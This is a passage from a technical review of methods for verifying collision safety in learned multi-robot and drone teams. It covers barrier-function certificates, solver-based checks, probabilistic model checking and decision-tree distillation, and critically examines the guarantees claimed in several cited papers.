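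They use these requirements to prove that one function can cover a team of any size. The theorem assumes that the rate condition holds for every robot, and that no two robots are in collision whenever all the h_i are zero or more. Any team that starts with all its h_i at zero or more then stays free of collisions. The proof applies the usual barrier argument to each interval between changes of neighbours, then joins the intervals, which works because no h_i jumps where the intervals meet. Zhang, Garg and Fan (2023) described an earlier version of the method in *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control*, but its theorem covered only one fixed team size, so it did not apply to a certificate trained for 16 robots and used with 17.

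The rate condition is still hard to check under the new theorem. When B moves, h_A changes, and B's command depends on B's own neighbours, which may be up to twice the sensing radius from A. A check for A therefore has to cover every arrangement of robots within that distance. In the GCBF+ experiments, the sensing radius is five robot diameters. About ninety other robots fit within that radius in two dimensions, so h_A alone could have about 360 inputs, counting a position and a velocity for each robot. The control benchmarks in the 2026 verification competition had at most six inputs.

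The theorem also assumes that each robot knows its neighbours' exact relative positions and can detect obstacles early enough to avoid them. Every robot must keep to commands that satisfy the rate condition, so the proof does not cover a drone with a failed motor or the drones around it.

### Eight robots in training, 1,024 in the tests

GCBF+ trains a policy and a candidate barrier function together. Both are graph neural networks, which take a set of objects and the links between them as input. The objects are the robots, their goals, and the points where laser scanner (LiDAR) beams hit obstacles. Each link carries a relative position and, for some types of robot, a relative velocity. One small network processes each link, another gives it a weight, and a final network turns the weighted sum into either h_i or a correction to the robot's command. The sum can have any number of terms, so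 the same networks work whether a robot has two neighbours or twenty.

Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the networks violate the conditions on sampled states:

loss = 0.2·Σ max(0, 0.02 − dh/dt − h) + Σ_safe max(0, 0.02 − h) + Σ_unsafe max(0, 0.02 + h) + control term

Each of the three sums is zero if its condition holds with a margin of 0.02 at every sampled state. The training program estimates dh/dt from the change in h over one time step.

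The control term in the loss trains the policy to stay close to a reference command. To compute this reference, an optimiser takes the commands of a simple controller that heads for the goal and ignores other robots, then finds the closest commands for the whole team that satisfy the rate condition. The optimiser needs data from all the robots at once, so it runs only during training, while the policy learns to produce similar commands from what one robot can observe. The 2023 version used the simple controller's own commands as the reference. Those commands are often unsafe, so the loss terms for safety and progress conflicted. The newer method largely removes that conflict.

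A sampled state isn't necessarily safe just because the drone hasn't collided yet, since it may be moving too fast to stop. For most vehicle types, GCBF+ runs the current policy 32 steps ahead, just under a second, and labels a state safe if no collision occurs in that time. It labels states already in collision unsafe and leaves the rest unlabeled. When Zhang and colleagues looked only four steps ahead, the safety rate dropped. Even with 32 steps, the label is an estimate, because a drone that would crash at step 33 counts as safe.

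Training used eight robots and took about three hours on a desktop computer. The tests simulated five types of vehicle, from points that can change velocity freely to a full flight model of the Crazyflie, a quadcopter weighing about 30 grams. In the tests without obstacles, the team grew from 8 to 1,024 robots in a space of fixed size. With more than 1,000 robots, the safety rate (the share of robots that never collide during a run) stayed above 80%.

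In other tests with 128 obstacles, over 98% of 1,024 robots reached their goals without a collision. This rate was higher than in the tests without obstacles, but the robots also had far more room. In the two-dimensional tests with double-integrator robots, which steer by accelerating, the density was a sixteenth of that in the obstacle-free tests. Crowding seems to matter more than the number of robots.

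A safety rate of 80% among 1,024 robots means that about 200 collide, and 98% means about 20. The theorem allows no collisions, so at least one of its assumptions failed in those runs. The trained function may not satisfy the rate condition everywhere, some of the random starting positions may have had a negative h, or robots may have collided because the simulator runs in discrete steps.

The main competing method in these tests was InforMARL, which uses reinforcement learning and penalises collisions in the reward. Its robots nearly always reached their goals but collided more often than GCBF+ robots. With the Crazyflie model, GCBF+ had a 45% higher success rate, which counts the robots that arrive without colliding. However, fewer GCBF+ robots reached their goals as the space became more crowded. Zhang and colleagues suspect deadlocks, in which robots block one another and the goal-seeking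 controller cannot resolve the conflict. The two example drones end in a deadlock, slowing down as the gap approaches 0.8 m and then hovering face to face forever, with h at 0.3. A barrier function can prove that they never collide, but another kind of certificate is needed to prove that they get past each other.

### What the Crazyflie flights add

Up to eight real Crazyflies used the policy to swap places across a circle. Six drones repeated the swap 32 times without a collision, and another eight times with large obstacles in the way. In other flights, the drones avoided an obstacle that a person moved among them, and four drones landed on moving ground robots. By the same statistical reasoning as for simulated missions, 32 flights without a collision give 95% confidence that fewer than about 9% of such flights end in one.

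Four base stations at the corners of the flight area provided the drones' positions, and a laptop computed all the commands 50 times a second. The drones had no laser scanners, so the laptop simulated the scans from those positions. The flights are good evidence that the policy copes with real motors and air, since it had learned on a much simpler model of motion. They didn't test whether it would work in the contaminated hall, where each drone has to find its own position and messages can get lost.

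### A theorem about valid certificates and a network that may not be one

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is "difficult, if not impossible" to verify formally that the trained networks always keep the system safe. Training brings the loss close to zero on sampled states, but the theorem requires the barrier function to meet its conditions at every state.

Even the requirements on arriving and departing neighbours hold only approximately. In recorded runs, a neighbour's weight fell towards zero as its distance approached R, although the loss had no term for this. But the weights come from a softmax, whose outputs are always greater than zero, so a departing neighbour still causes a small jump in h, which the theorem does not allow. Multiplying the weights by a factor like (1 − d/R)² should fix this problem. The rate condition is much harder to satisfy, since it has to hold for every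 arrangement of neighbours.

### A solver that checks only the signs

A different group, Zhang, Li and colleagues, did run a solver on a learned certificate for drone teams in *Learning Verified Safe Neural Network Controllers for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (AAAI 2025). Their method, VSMANC, also trains a policy and a barrier function together, with all three conditions in the loss, and all the drones share both.

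The danger zone in VSMANC is larger than the collision distance. In each step, a drone is assumed to have probability β of making the worst possible move, straight towards its nearest neighbour. If the required level of safety is P, the extra margin is

margin = top speed × time step × log(1 − P) / log β

For drones that fly at 1 m/s and act every 0.1 s, with β = 0.1 and P = 0.999, the margin is 0.3 m, so the danger zone extends to 0.8 m. The formula multiplies the probabilities of successive bad moves as if they were independent. That is optimistic for a neural network, because a network that gives a bad command will probably give another 0.1 s later, when the situation has barely changed.

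The barrier network is too complicated for Marabou, the solver that Amir and colleagues used on their 780 policies, so VSMANC distils it into a smaller student network. Marabou then checks that the student's output is zero or more at all starting positions, negative throughout the danger zone, and zero or more everywhere outside it. The rate condition is part of the training loss, but Marabou does not check it for either network.

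This omission is serious because the rate condition is the only one that involves the robots' motion. Suppose the two example drones' networks always output a full-speed-ahead command. The function h = g − 0.5 would still pass every sign check, and from a gap of 1.8 m the drones would collide in 0.65 seconds. Marabou never receives the policy network, so a successful check can't show that the policy is safe.

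For drones with momentum, the missing check conflicts with the others, so adding it would not be enough. In VSMANC's model, a new command changes a drone's position only from the second step on, so a drone just outside the danger zone and flying towards it will be inside at the next step. The sign checks require h to be zero or more before that step and negative after it, which violates the rate condition. In the GCBF+ paper, Zhang and colleagues make the general point that if some states outside the unsafe set lead unavoidably into it, no valid barrier function can be positive on all of them. VSMANC's function also receives positions without velocities, so it can't distinguish a drone drifting past from one about to hit something.

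The sign checks also don't carry over from the student to the original network. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on 100 random states using the F1 score, which is 1 when both networks flag exactly the same states as violations. The best student scored 0.69, and some larger students did worse. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that distillation may weaken the guarantee.

The solver was still useful as a source of training data. Each time it finds a state where the student has the wrong sign, VSMANC retrains the original network on that state, a method called counterexample-guided retraining. In tests with 32 drones, leaving out this retraining lowered the safety rate from 0.99 to about 0.90. In the most favourable setting, five rounds of retraining raised the rate to 0.998 with the solver's counterexamples and to 0.968 with counterexamples from random sampling. The solver seems to be much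 better than random sampling at finding states where the network is wrong, and retraining on those states improves the policy without proving anything about it.

VSMANC was trained with eight drones and then run with up to 1,024 in simulation. In the outdoor test, also simulated, ten drones completed 20 runs without a collision.

### Certificates that let robots make way for one another

*Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) addresses both the missing verification and the missing proof of arrival. Each robot gets a barrier function h_i and a Lyapunov function V_i, which is zero at the robot's goal and positive everywhere else. If V_i keeps falling towards zero, the robot reaches its goal. The certificate is vector-valued, meaning it is a list with one pair of functions per robot instead of a single function of the whole team.

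Requiring every V_i to fall all the time would be too strict, because robots sometimes have to back up to let others through. Zhou and colleagues therefore let the condition for one robot depend on its neighbours' values. For two drones it could look like this:

dV_A/dt ≤ −2·V_A + 0.5·V_B

dV_B/dt ≤ −2·V_B + 0.5·V_A

If V_A = 1 and V_B = 6, the bound for A is +1, so A may move away from its goal for a while to make room for B. Adding the two lines shows that the total V_A + V_B still falls at a rate of at least 1.5 times its value, so both drones eventually arrive. For larger teams, the coefficients form a matrix whose off-diagonal entries must be nonnegative and whose eigenvalues must all have negative real parts.

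The barrier functions are linked in a similar way. The rate at which h_i changes must be at least a weighted sum of the h values of robot i and its neighbours, and the neighbours' weights can't be negative. When h_i reaches zero while its neighbours' values are zero or more, the sum is also zero or more, so h_i can't fall below zero.

Unlike GCBF+, the definition does not require h_i to stay the same when a neighbour comes into range, but the safety proof assumes that each h_i changes smoothly. As written, the proof therefore establishes safety only while every robot keeps the same neighbours.

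### Training against the verifier

The method starts with a policy from reinforcement learning or imitation and trains it together with the certificate. A verifier then checks the conditions, including the rate conditions. If it finds a state that violates one of them, the program adds that state and 20 slightly altered copies to the training data and trains again. The loop ends when the verifier finds no more violations, or after 100 rounds. It may never succeed, because fixing one violation can create others elsewhere. If it succeeds, the proof comes entirely from the last check, which covers the exact networks the robots would use. In VSMANC, the last check covers only the student.

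Verifiers of this kind work on models that move in steps. Zhou and colleagues also replace the equations of motion with a neural network trained to approximate them. To make the result apply to the original system in continuous time, they require each rate condition to hold with a margin. For the barrier function it is

margin = ½·T·(L_h·L_x + L_r)·M + L_h·ε

T is the time step, M is the fastest rate at which the state can change, and ε is the largest error of the learned model of motion. The L terms bound how steeply h, the motion, and the rate of change of h can vary between states. The part with T accounts for changes in the state between steps, and the part with ε accounts for the model's error.

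A margin for model error demands more of the robots. Suppose the model may be wrong by 0.05 m/s about how fast the gap between the two example drones changes. At a gap of exactly 0.5 m, hovering is then no longer enough. The drones must move apart at 0.05 m/s or more in the model, so their present networks would fail the check and need retraining.

The value of ε is a weak point because Zhou and colleagues set it to the largest error they measure on a grid of states, and the error between grid points could be larger. A fully rigorous bound would add an allowance for how much the error can grow between grid points. Without that allowance, the proof depends on the grid being fine enough.

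### From three vehicles to 300

The cost of the retraining loop rises quickly with the size of the team. For platoons, lines of vehicles that follow a leader, Zhou and colleagues report these times for training and verification together:

| Following vehicles | New certificate for each size | Certificate reused from three vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 37 minutes | about 37 minutes |
| 6 | about 2 hours | no figure given |
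| 30 | timed out | about 37 minutes |
| 300 | timed out | about 37 minutes |

The right-hand column depends on a theorem about systems with the same structure. If each robot in one system corresponds to a different robot in a verified system, with matching neighbours and matching motion, it inherits that robot's policy and certificate. But 300 vehicles can't each correspond to a different vehicle in a platoon of three. As printed, the theorem extends a proof only to systems of the same size or smaller, while the paper uses it to extend proofs to larger ones.

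A different argument might close part of the gap. If every vehicle in the long platoon has the same surroundings as some vehicle in the short one, each safety check in the long platoon repeats one the verifier has already done. This could work for barrier functions, but only if vehicles in the middle of the long platoon depend on just a few others. In the three-vehicle experiment, every vehicle shared its state with the others.

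A proof that the robots reach their goal is harder to extend to a larger team, because the eigenvalue condition applies to the whole matrix. Whether it extends depends on which robots react to which others. Suppose robots stand in a line, with −1 on the diagonal of the matrix and 0.6 for each adjacent robot. For three robots the largest eigenvalue is −0.15 and the proof works. For five it is +0.04 and the proof fails, even though every robot in the line of five has the same surroundings as some robot in the line of three. This can't happen in a platoon where each vehicle reacts only to the one ahead, because the eigenvalues are then the diagonal entries.

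All the experiments were simulations. Four wheeled robots kept formation while passing three obstacles. In the platoon with three followers, the average time to collision was 27.9 seconds with the new certificates, 27.4 with the original policy and 24.0 with certificates that ignore cooperation. Speed control was slightly less accurate with the new certificates than with the original policy. The paper leaves delays, disturbances and real robots to future work.

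### Verifying the rate condition in larger networks

The rate condition is harder to verify than the sign conditions because it involves products. The rate of change of h is the sum, over all directions, of the slope of h in each direction times the robots' speed in that direction. The slope of a neural network is itself a product with one factor per layer.

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, extend the linear bounds that network verifiers use so that they also cover slopes and products. If a is at least a₁ and b is at least b₁, then (a − a₁)(b − b₁) can't be negative. Multiplying out gives

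a·b ≥ a₁·b + a·b₁ − a₁·b₁

The right-hand side contains no product of a and b, so a computer can handle it quickly. Applying this layer by layer gives linear bounds on the network's slope. Applying it once more to the product of slope and speed gives a linear bound on the rate of change of h.

The method combines these bounds with branch and bound. It divides the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three). If the bounds leave a piece undecided, the method splits it along its longest edge. If it proves all the conditions on every piece, the network is a valid control barrier function.

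The method verified the whole state space on all six test problems. On two of them it took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal, a solver that works with the exact nonlinear formulas, took 11 and 30 minutes. It also verified a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons in under two and a half minutes, while dReal ran out of time. The hardest problem took 36 minutes and about three million pieces. Its network was no larger than the one verified in 1.7 seconds, so the difficulty came from the system rather than the network.

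Dividing the state space into simplices will probably scale poorly with team size, because the standard way to cut an n-dimensional cube into simplices produces n! pieces. Two drones in three dimensions have six relative position and velocity coordinates, which gives 720 pieces before any refinement. Three drones have twelve, which gives about 479 million.

For systems with a choice of commands, Vertovec and colleagues verify that a safe command exists at every state. An engineer could use that result to correct a learned policy's commands during operation. Proving the policy safe without such corrections would require including the policy network in the equations of motion. The method can in principle handle this because it also accepts motion described by a neural network.

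| Method | Trained | Proved | Tested in simulation | Tested on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCBF+, from Zhang and colleagues | Barrier function and policy, with 8 robots | A valid certificate covers any team size; the trained network is unverified | Up to 1,024 robots; over 80% without a collision in teams of more than 1,000 | Up to 8 Crazyflies, with external positioning and a laptop computing the commands |
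| VSMANC, from Zhang and colleagues | Barrier function and policy; 8 drones in the test of larger teams | Sign conditions only, checked on a distilled student | Up to 1,024 drones | None |
| Reach-while-avoid certificates, from Zhou and colleagues | Barrier functions, Lyapunov functions and policies, for 4 robots and for small platoons | Sign and rate conditions for small platoons, if the measured model error is a true bound; the printed theorem does not cover reuse in larger ones | 4 robots; a leader with 3 following vehicles | None |
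| Linear bounds, from Vertovec and colleagues | Barrier functions for six control problems | All conditions, in the sense that a safe command exists | No robot teams | None |

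## How can the probability of failure be computed?

A valid barrier function rules out collisions, but researchers have rarely managed to verify one for a team with learned policies. An operator may instead accept a small, known risk of collision. Probabilistic model checking computes this risk from a model in which the next state depends partly on chance.

Researchers have computed the probability of failure for learned teams either before or after training. Some verify a coarse plan first and let the robots learn only within it. Others train the team, replace its networks with something simpler, and check the replacement.

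### A collision risk worked out by hand

The basic model is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. These probabilities depend only on the present state and not on how the system got there. Suppose that, every ten seconds, two drones in the contaminated hall are in one of four states: apart, close, finished or collided. The last two end the mission. The probabilities here are invented:

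| Present state | Next: apart | Next: close | Next: finished | Next: collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apart | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Close | 99% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

Let a be the probability that drones now apart will ever collide, and c the same probability for drones now close. Each must equal the average of the values one step later:

a = 0.90·a + 0.05·c

c = 0.99·a + 0.01

The first equation gives a = 0.5·c. Putting this into the second gives c = 0.495·c + 0.01, so c is about 0.0198 and a is about 0.0099. Drones that start apart have a 0.99% chance of colliding before they finish.

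A deadline makes the calculation simpler. Within three steps, the drones can collide in only two ways. They can become close in the first step and collide in the second, with probability 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or stay apart in the first step, become close in the second and collide in the third, with probability 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00045. The total is 0.00095, or 0.095%. Programs such as PRISM and Storm do the same kind of calculation for models with millions of states.

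The result is only as accurate as the numbers in the table. If the chance of a collision from the close state is 1.1% instead of 1%, it rises to 1.09%, and a team that met a 1% limit would no longer meet it. The chain also treats all close encounters alike, whether the drones are drifting past each other or heading straight at each other.

### Choices, costs and a language for properties

A Markov decision process adds choices to a Markov chain. Suppose drones that get close can either back off, with the probabilities in the table, or carry on working. If they carry on, they have a 50% chance of finishing, a 47% chance of separating and a 3% chance of colliding. Always carrying on raises the collision risk from 0.99% to 1.96%, but shortens the average mission from about 3.5 minutes to 2.3. Once a policy fixes every choice, the decision process becomes a Markov chain. A model checker can therefore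 search a decision process for the safest policy, or compute the risk of a given policy.

Engineers state the requirements in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). F means "eventually", so the formula P≤0.01 [F collided] requires the probability of ever colliding to be at most 1%. G means "always", so P≥0.95 [G separated] requires the drones to keep their distance throughout at least 95% of missions. A formula that starts with R limits the expected total of a quantity that accumulates during the mission, such as time or battery use.

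### Verifying a plan before the robots learn

Riley, Calinescu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Quantitative Verification for Assured Multi-Agent Policies*, start from a plan. Their method is called Assured Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning. In their example, two simulated robots patrol six rooms of a nuclear plant, one of them highly radioactive. The robots have to meet three requirements:

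- P≥0.80 [F finished]: with at least 80% probability, they visit every room three times.
- R≥0.35 [F finished]: the battery charge does not drop below 35%.
- R≤0.20 [F finished]: the total risk of radiation damage is at most 20%.

First, an engineer builds a small Markov decision process that includes only what is relevant to these requirements. Its states record which room each robot is in and how often the robots have visited each room. Every move uses battery charge, and every trip into the radioactive room adds 3% to 7% risk, depending on which hallways the robot uses. PRISM then searches for plans that keep battery use and risk low, and the engineer picks one. Finally, the robots learn in a more detailed simulator using Q-learning, which keeps a running score for every action in every state. They can choose only actions that the plan permits.

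The method adds the risks of separate trips. Three trips by the safest route give 3 × 3% = 9%. If the trips are independent, the true probability of at least one damaging exposure is 1 − 0.97³, or about 8.7%. The sum is always an upper bound on the true probability, as long as the risk for each trip is right.

In the model code that Riley and colleagues print, every move succeeds with certainty. Radiation damage only adds to a running total, and a damaged robot carries on as before. In a model like this, a fixed plan finishes with probability 1 or 0, so requiring 80% rather than 100% makes no real difference. PRISM is solving a planning problem with a risk budget. A fuller model would give each move a chance of failing and include what the other robot does after a breakdown.

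Across 200 practice patrols, the restricted robots learned faster than the unrestricted ones and stayed within the risk limit throughout. The unrestricted robots needed more than 150 patrols to learn to complete the task reliably. Their final policy had the lowest possible radiation risk, 9%, but did not meet the battery requirement. The restricted robots met all the limits at a somewhat higher radiation risk.

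Riley (2022), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints*, tested the method on larger maps. On a map with eight patrol points and a 10% limit on radiation risk, the risk stayed around 7% during training, whereas unrestricted robots repeatedly exceeded the limit. On a second map, with a 20% limit, three different learning algorithms ended with risks of 10%, 11% and 15%. A third map had two light robots and a heavier one with radiation shielding. PRISM's plan gave the shielded robot short routes, almost all of them into irradiated areas, and left the long journeys to the others. In another test, three robots with neural networks collected flags in a building with security cameras. Under the plan, the team should collect seven of the nine flags, and after training it usually came within one of that number.

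The restrictions didn't prevent every hazard during training. Riley and colleagues had classed a flat battery as a safety problem, because someone may have to go in and fetch the robot. On the second map, restricted robots still ran out of battery in some practice patrols, as late as the 130th with one algorithm. This probably happened because a robot can waste charge by repeating moves that the plan permits. Because moves can be repeated, a limit on total radiation holds only if the restrictions also cap the number of trips.

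A large advantage of this approach is that nobody has to analyze the neural network. If software removes every forbidden action from the robot's list, the network cannot choose one, whatever its parameters are. But the guarantee covers only what the small model contains, and Riley and colleagues warn that it may fail if the model leaves out something important. For example, their radiation figures use the average time a robot spends in the room, but two robots that block each other in the doorway would stay longer. In the contaminated hall, a plan of this kind could limit how often each drone enters the most radioactive corner, but it couldn't guarantee that the drones stay 0.5 m apart, because a model made of rooms contains no distances.

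### Turning trained networks into trees

After training, Farooq and Iqbal check their grid-world drones directly for collisions. PRISM can't take a neural network as input, so they distil each drone's network into a decision tree. This is a flow chart of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the nearest target is within a certain distance. Each path ends in a leaf that specifies one action.

The trees were trained on 100,000 recorded decisions and tested on 20,000 others. For a team of five drones, they chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of the test cases, a share called fidelity. Fidelity depended heavily on the inputs. It was 78.2% with only the drones' raw observations, 89.4% after adding calculated distances and positions, 94.7% after also adding information about messages, and 97.9% after also adding information about the progress of the mission. A typical tree has about 1,800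 tests.

PRISM works with a finite number of states, so every test in a tree has to use whole numbers. Squared distances on a grid are always whole numbers, so "distance at most 3.5" becomes "squared distance at most 12". The need for finite states also makes teams with a fixed list of messages easier to check. Farooq and Iqbal tried two other kinds of team whose messages are lists of continuous numbers, and had to sort those messages into 128 groups first. Fidelity fell to about 85%, and the checks took around three hours instead of 52 minutes.

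Chance enters the model in three places:

- The drones start at random positions.
- At each leaf, the drone takes the tree's action with a probability measured on test data (94% on average) and otherwise a random different one.
- PRISM checks two drones at a time, and the others move at random according to a table of 48 typical situations, filled in from 1,000 simulated missions.

The second of these assumes that a tree's mistakes are independent, but real mistakes tend to recur in similar situations, as do the bad moves in VSMANC's margin formula.

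### Sixteen of eighteen properties

Farooq and Iqbal checked 18 properties, and the five-drone team met 16, including all five safety properties. In the model, the probability of a collision during a 200-step mission is 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. The team missed the other two properties because it did not capture all three targets as often as required and its drones did not divide the work as clearly as required. One of the properties it met is that every mission ends, which is guaranteed because the simulator stops after 200 steps.

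In this model, two drones collide only if they occupy the same cell. Two drones that swap neighbouring cells in one step would hit each other in a real hall, but the model does not register this as a collision. A separate property about minimum distance should catch most such cases.

To see whether the results also hold for the networks, Farooq and Iqbal ran 10,000 simulated missions with the networks themselves and compared six of the properties:

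| Property | Limit | Tree model | Networks in simulation | Difference, in points | Stated 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Leaving the grid | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 | 0.26 |
| Minimum distance kept | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 | 0.29 |
| At least one target captured | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 | 0.25 |
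| All three targets captured | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 | 0.98 |
| Coordinated capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 | 0.68 |

Every safety difference in the table is larger than its 95% margin, although the paper describes the differences as within the margins. The tree model and the networks therefore behave measurably differently. The networks do better than the model in all six cases, which is the safer direction for an error, but the method does not guarantee this for another team. The paper also reports a task success rate of 73.8% for these networks, which is hard to reconcile with 48.2% if success means capturing all three targets.

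### What 97.9% fidelity guarantees

Farooq and Iqbal give a formula for the worst case. If a tree differs from its network in a share ε of decisions and a mission has H steps, then

collision probability of the network ≤ collision probability of the tree + H·ε

The bound holds because the two behave identically until they first disagree, and the chance of any disagreement in H steps is at most H times the chance in one step. With the study's numbers, the right-hand side is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that this is uninformative, since no probability can exceed 1.

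A tree with 97.9% fidelity disagrees with its network about four times in a 200-step mission, so a team of five drones has about 21 disagreements per mission. Any one of these can change what happens next, so the formula for a team should also multiply by the number of drones. If the collision risk in the tree model is 0.3%, the trees would need a fidelity of at least 99.9993% for the formula to guarantee a risk below 1%. Using larger trees, with a maximum depth of 20 tests instead of 15, raised fidelity only from 97.9% to 98.3%, and the check took 71% longer.

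Fidelity also averages over all situations, most of which involve no danger. Farooq and Iqbal report that only 7% of the disagreements happened when another drone was within two cells, and they think this explains why the safety results agree so well. Judging that explanation requires knowing how often drones are that close. Disagreements near another drone make up 7% of 2.1%, or about 0.15% of all decisions. If drones were that close in half of all decisions, the trees would be wrong in only 0.3% of the dangerous ones, but if they were that close in 1% of decisions, the trees would be wrong in about 15%. A more useful measure of fidelity would count only decisions in which a wrong move could cause a collision.

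### Adding up the pairs

The model checker computes a collision probability for each pair of drones. To get a figure for the team, Farooq and Iqbal add these up:

P(any collision) ≤ sum of P(drones i and j collide) over all pairs

This is called the union bound. It holds even if collisions between different pairs are related, because a mission with several collisions counts several times on the right but only once on the left. The three drones in the hall form three pairs, each with a 0.1% risk of collision, so the team's risk is at most 0.3%.

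| Drones | Pairs | Fidelity | Sum over pairs | Comparison figure | Time for all checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 98.2% | 0.12% | 0.10%, from a model of the whole team | 18 minutes |
| 5 | 10 | 97.9% | 0.3% | 0.2%, from simulation | 52 minutes |
| 7 | 21 | 96.8% | 0.41% | 0.38%, from simulation | 3 hours 46 minutes |

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the team size. For the 45 pairs in a team of ten, a risk of 0.03% per pair adds up to 1.35%. This is above the 1% limit, although Farooq and Iqbal describe it as approaching the limit. At the same rate, the bound for a team of 100 drones would be about 149%, which is useless.

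If the 45 pairs in a ten-drone team collided independently of one another, though, the true risk would be 1.34%, almost the same as the sum. The risk goes up mainly because more drones have more chances to collide, not because of the bound. The bound becomes too pessimistic when the sum is large or when a single incident involves several pairs. The 0.03% is also an assumption. The average risk per pair in the seven-drone team was about 0.02%, and at that rate the sum for ten drones would be about 0.9% and the team would pass.

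The bound is valid only if the probability for each pair is correct. ReBAR, the geometric method for checking pairs, allows the other robots to be anywhere. This model instead has them move as they did on average in 1,000 recorded missions, so an unusual move by a third drone has little effect on the result. Farooq and Iqbal estimate the resulting error at no more than 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points for the 21 pairs in a team of seven. Adding this to the 0.41% bound gives 2.09%, about twice the 1% limit, although they say the total stays well below 1%. Even the five-drone team would reach 1.1%.

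The 0.08 is how much the collision estimate changed when it was computed from half as much data, which shows how sensitive the estimate is to sample size. It is not really a worst case either, because an error that affects both halves of the data equally would not show up.

### Where the 1% limit comes from

Farooq and Iqbal write that an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires drones to have less than a 1% probability of losing separation. The current edition, the FAA's *Pilots’ Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022), sets no probability limit. It is a non-mandatory guide for human pilots, with advice on spotting other aircraft, and mentions drones only as something pilots should look out for. Farooq and Iqbal cite the 1983 edition, but the official summary of that edition, the FAA's *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (1983), also describes advice to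 pilots about the hazards of midair collisions.

The drones in the tree model lost separation, meaning they came too close, in 2.8% of missions, so they would fail the 1% rule if it existed. The researchers set the limit at 5% for loss of separation and 1% for collisions.

The researchers therefore chose the 1% limit themselves. At ten missions a day, a 1% risk per mission means a collision about every ten days, and a 0.3% risk means about one a month.

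### What the model check adds to simulation

The 10,000 simulated missions are enough to show that the five-drone team's collision probability is clearly below 1% in this simulator. The estimate is 0.2%, give or take 0.09 percentage points. The simulations are more direct evidence than the model check because they used the real networks, rather than trees with random mistakes at the leaves and a table of average neighbours. The model check also relies on the simulations, because they are the reason to believe that the tree results apply to the networks.

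Model checking has a clearer advantage when failures are very rare. Simulation needs about three million missions without a collision to show that collisions happen in fewer than one in a million missions. A model checker does not need more missions when the probability is smaller. But its model has to be accurate enough, and the one in this study differs from the networks by 0.1 percentage points, which is a thousand times the one-in-a-million risk.

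A model checker also computes the risk for every starting state. In the hand-solved example, drones that start close together have twice the risk of drones that start apart. Farooq and Iqbal report only the average over random starting positions, and they note that their results don't cover drones that start in a cluster. Drones entering a contaminated hall would probably all start at the same door. Farooq and Iqbal's software can repeat the check with other starting positions without training new trees.

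The trees can also help explain a failure. When the team didn't divide up its work, Farooq and Iqbal looked at the relevant parts of the trees and found that they mostly tested the distance to the nearest target and the number of neighbours in radio range. Nothing in the trees assigned a target to a particular drone. An engineer could use this finding to change the training, whereas a simulation would only have shown how often the team failed.

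Avoiding the trees would be better still. Farooq and Iqbal mention COOL-MC, a tool that runs the trained network itself in each state the model can reach and builds the Markov chain from the network's actual choices. This removes the fidelity problem. They say the approach works for single agents but can't yet handle teams whose members communicate.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

An interval Markov chain gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single number. The model checker uses the worst value in each range to compute an upper bound on the probability of failure. This bound is conservative if every true probability lies within its range.

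Suppose that, in the hand-solved example, we know only that close drones collide with a probability between 0.5% and 1.5%. Solving the equations at both ends gives a mission risk between 0.50% and 1.48%. The single value of 1% gave a risk of 0.99%, which met the 1% limit. With the range, we can neither prove nor refute that the mission meets the limit, so someone has to collect more data or make the drones safer.

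Farooq and Iqbal suggest this as a way to make their own results conservative. They would replace the table of average neighbours with ranges calculated from the recorded missions at 99% confidence. They have not run this check, but they expect it to take two to three times as long and to raise the bound on collisions from 0.3% to about 0.8%, which is still under the limit.

The projection looks optimistic because it assumes ranges 0.03 to 0.05 wide from a median of 87 samples per situation. With 87 samples, the standard method they name (Clopper-Pearson) never gives a 99% range narrower than about 0.059, even for an event that never occurred. In the hand-solved example, 87 close encounters without a collision would only show that the chance of colliding is below 5.9%, which allows a mission risk as high as 5.6%. Showing that the mission risk is below 1% would take about 520 encounters without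 a collision.

The trees need even more data. A tree has about 1,800 leaves, so 20,000 test decisions leave about 11 for each. Even if the tree and the network agreed in all 11, the network could still choose a different action up to 38% of the time. A simulator can easily produce a hundred times as many decisions, which would reduce this limit to about 0.5%. The confidence level also applies to each range separately. With 44 ranges at 99% each, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 44%, so each range must be wider for the whole result to hold with 99% confidence.

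More data doesn't solve the problem of grouping different situations together. Suppose one close encounter in ten is head-on and ends in a collision 9.1% of the time, while the rest end in one 0.1% of the time. The average is 1%, and with enough data the range around it becomes very narrow. But if a fallen pipe turns every encounter in the hall into a head-on one, the true value is 9.1%, and the mission risk is over 8%. A conservative range has to include the collision probability in the worst situation in the group, which can't be found from data about the average. One way to find it would be to compute sound bounds on the network's output for all the situations in a group, using the kind of verifier that already works on small networks.

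## What protects the team when sensors, radio links or robots fail?

The calculations so far assume that motors, sensors and radios keep working within the limits of the model. In a contaminated hall, some eventually won't. Engineers can include a failure in the model so that the proof covers it, or they can add software that detects problems during operation and takes over from the learned policy. Most teams need both, because a model that allows every failure at once is usually too pessimistic for any proof to succeed.

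### Putting failures into the model

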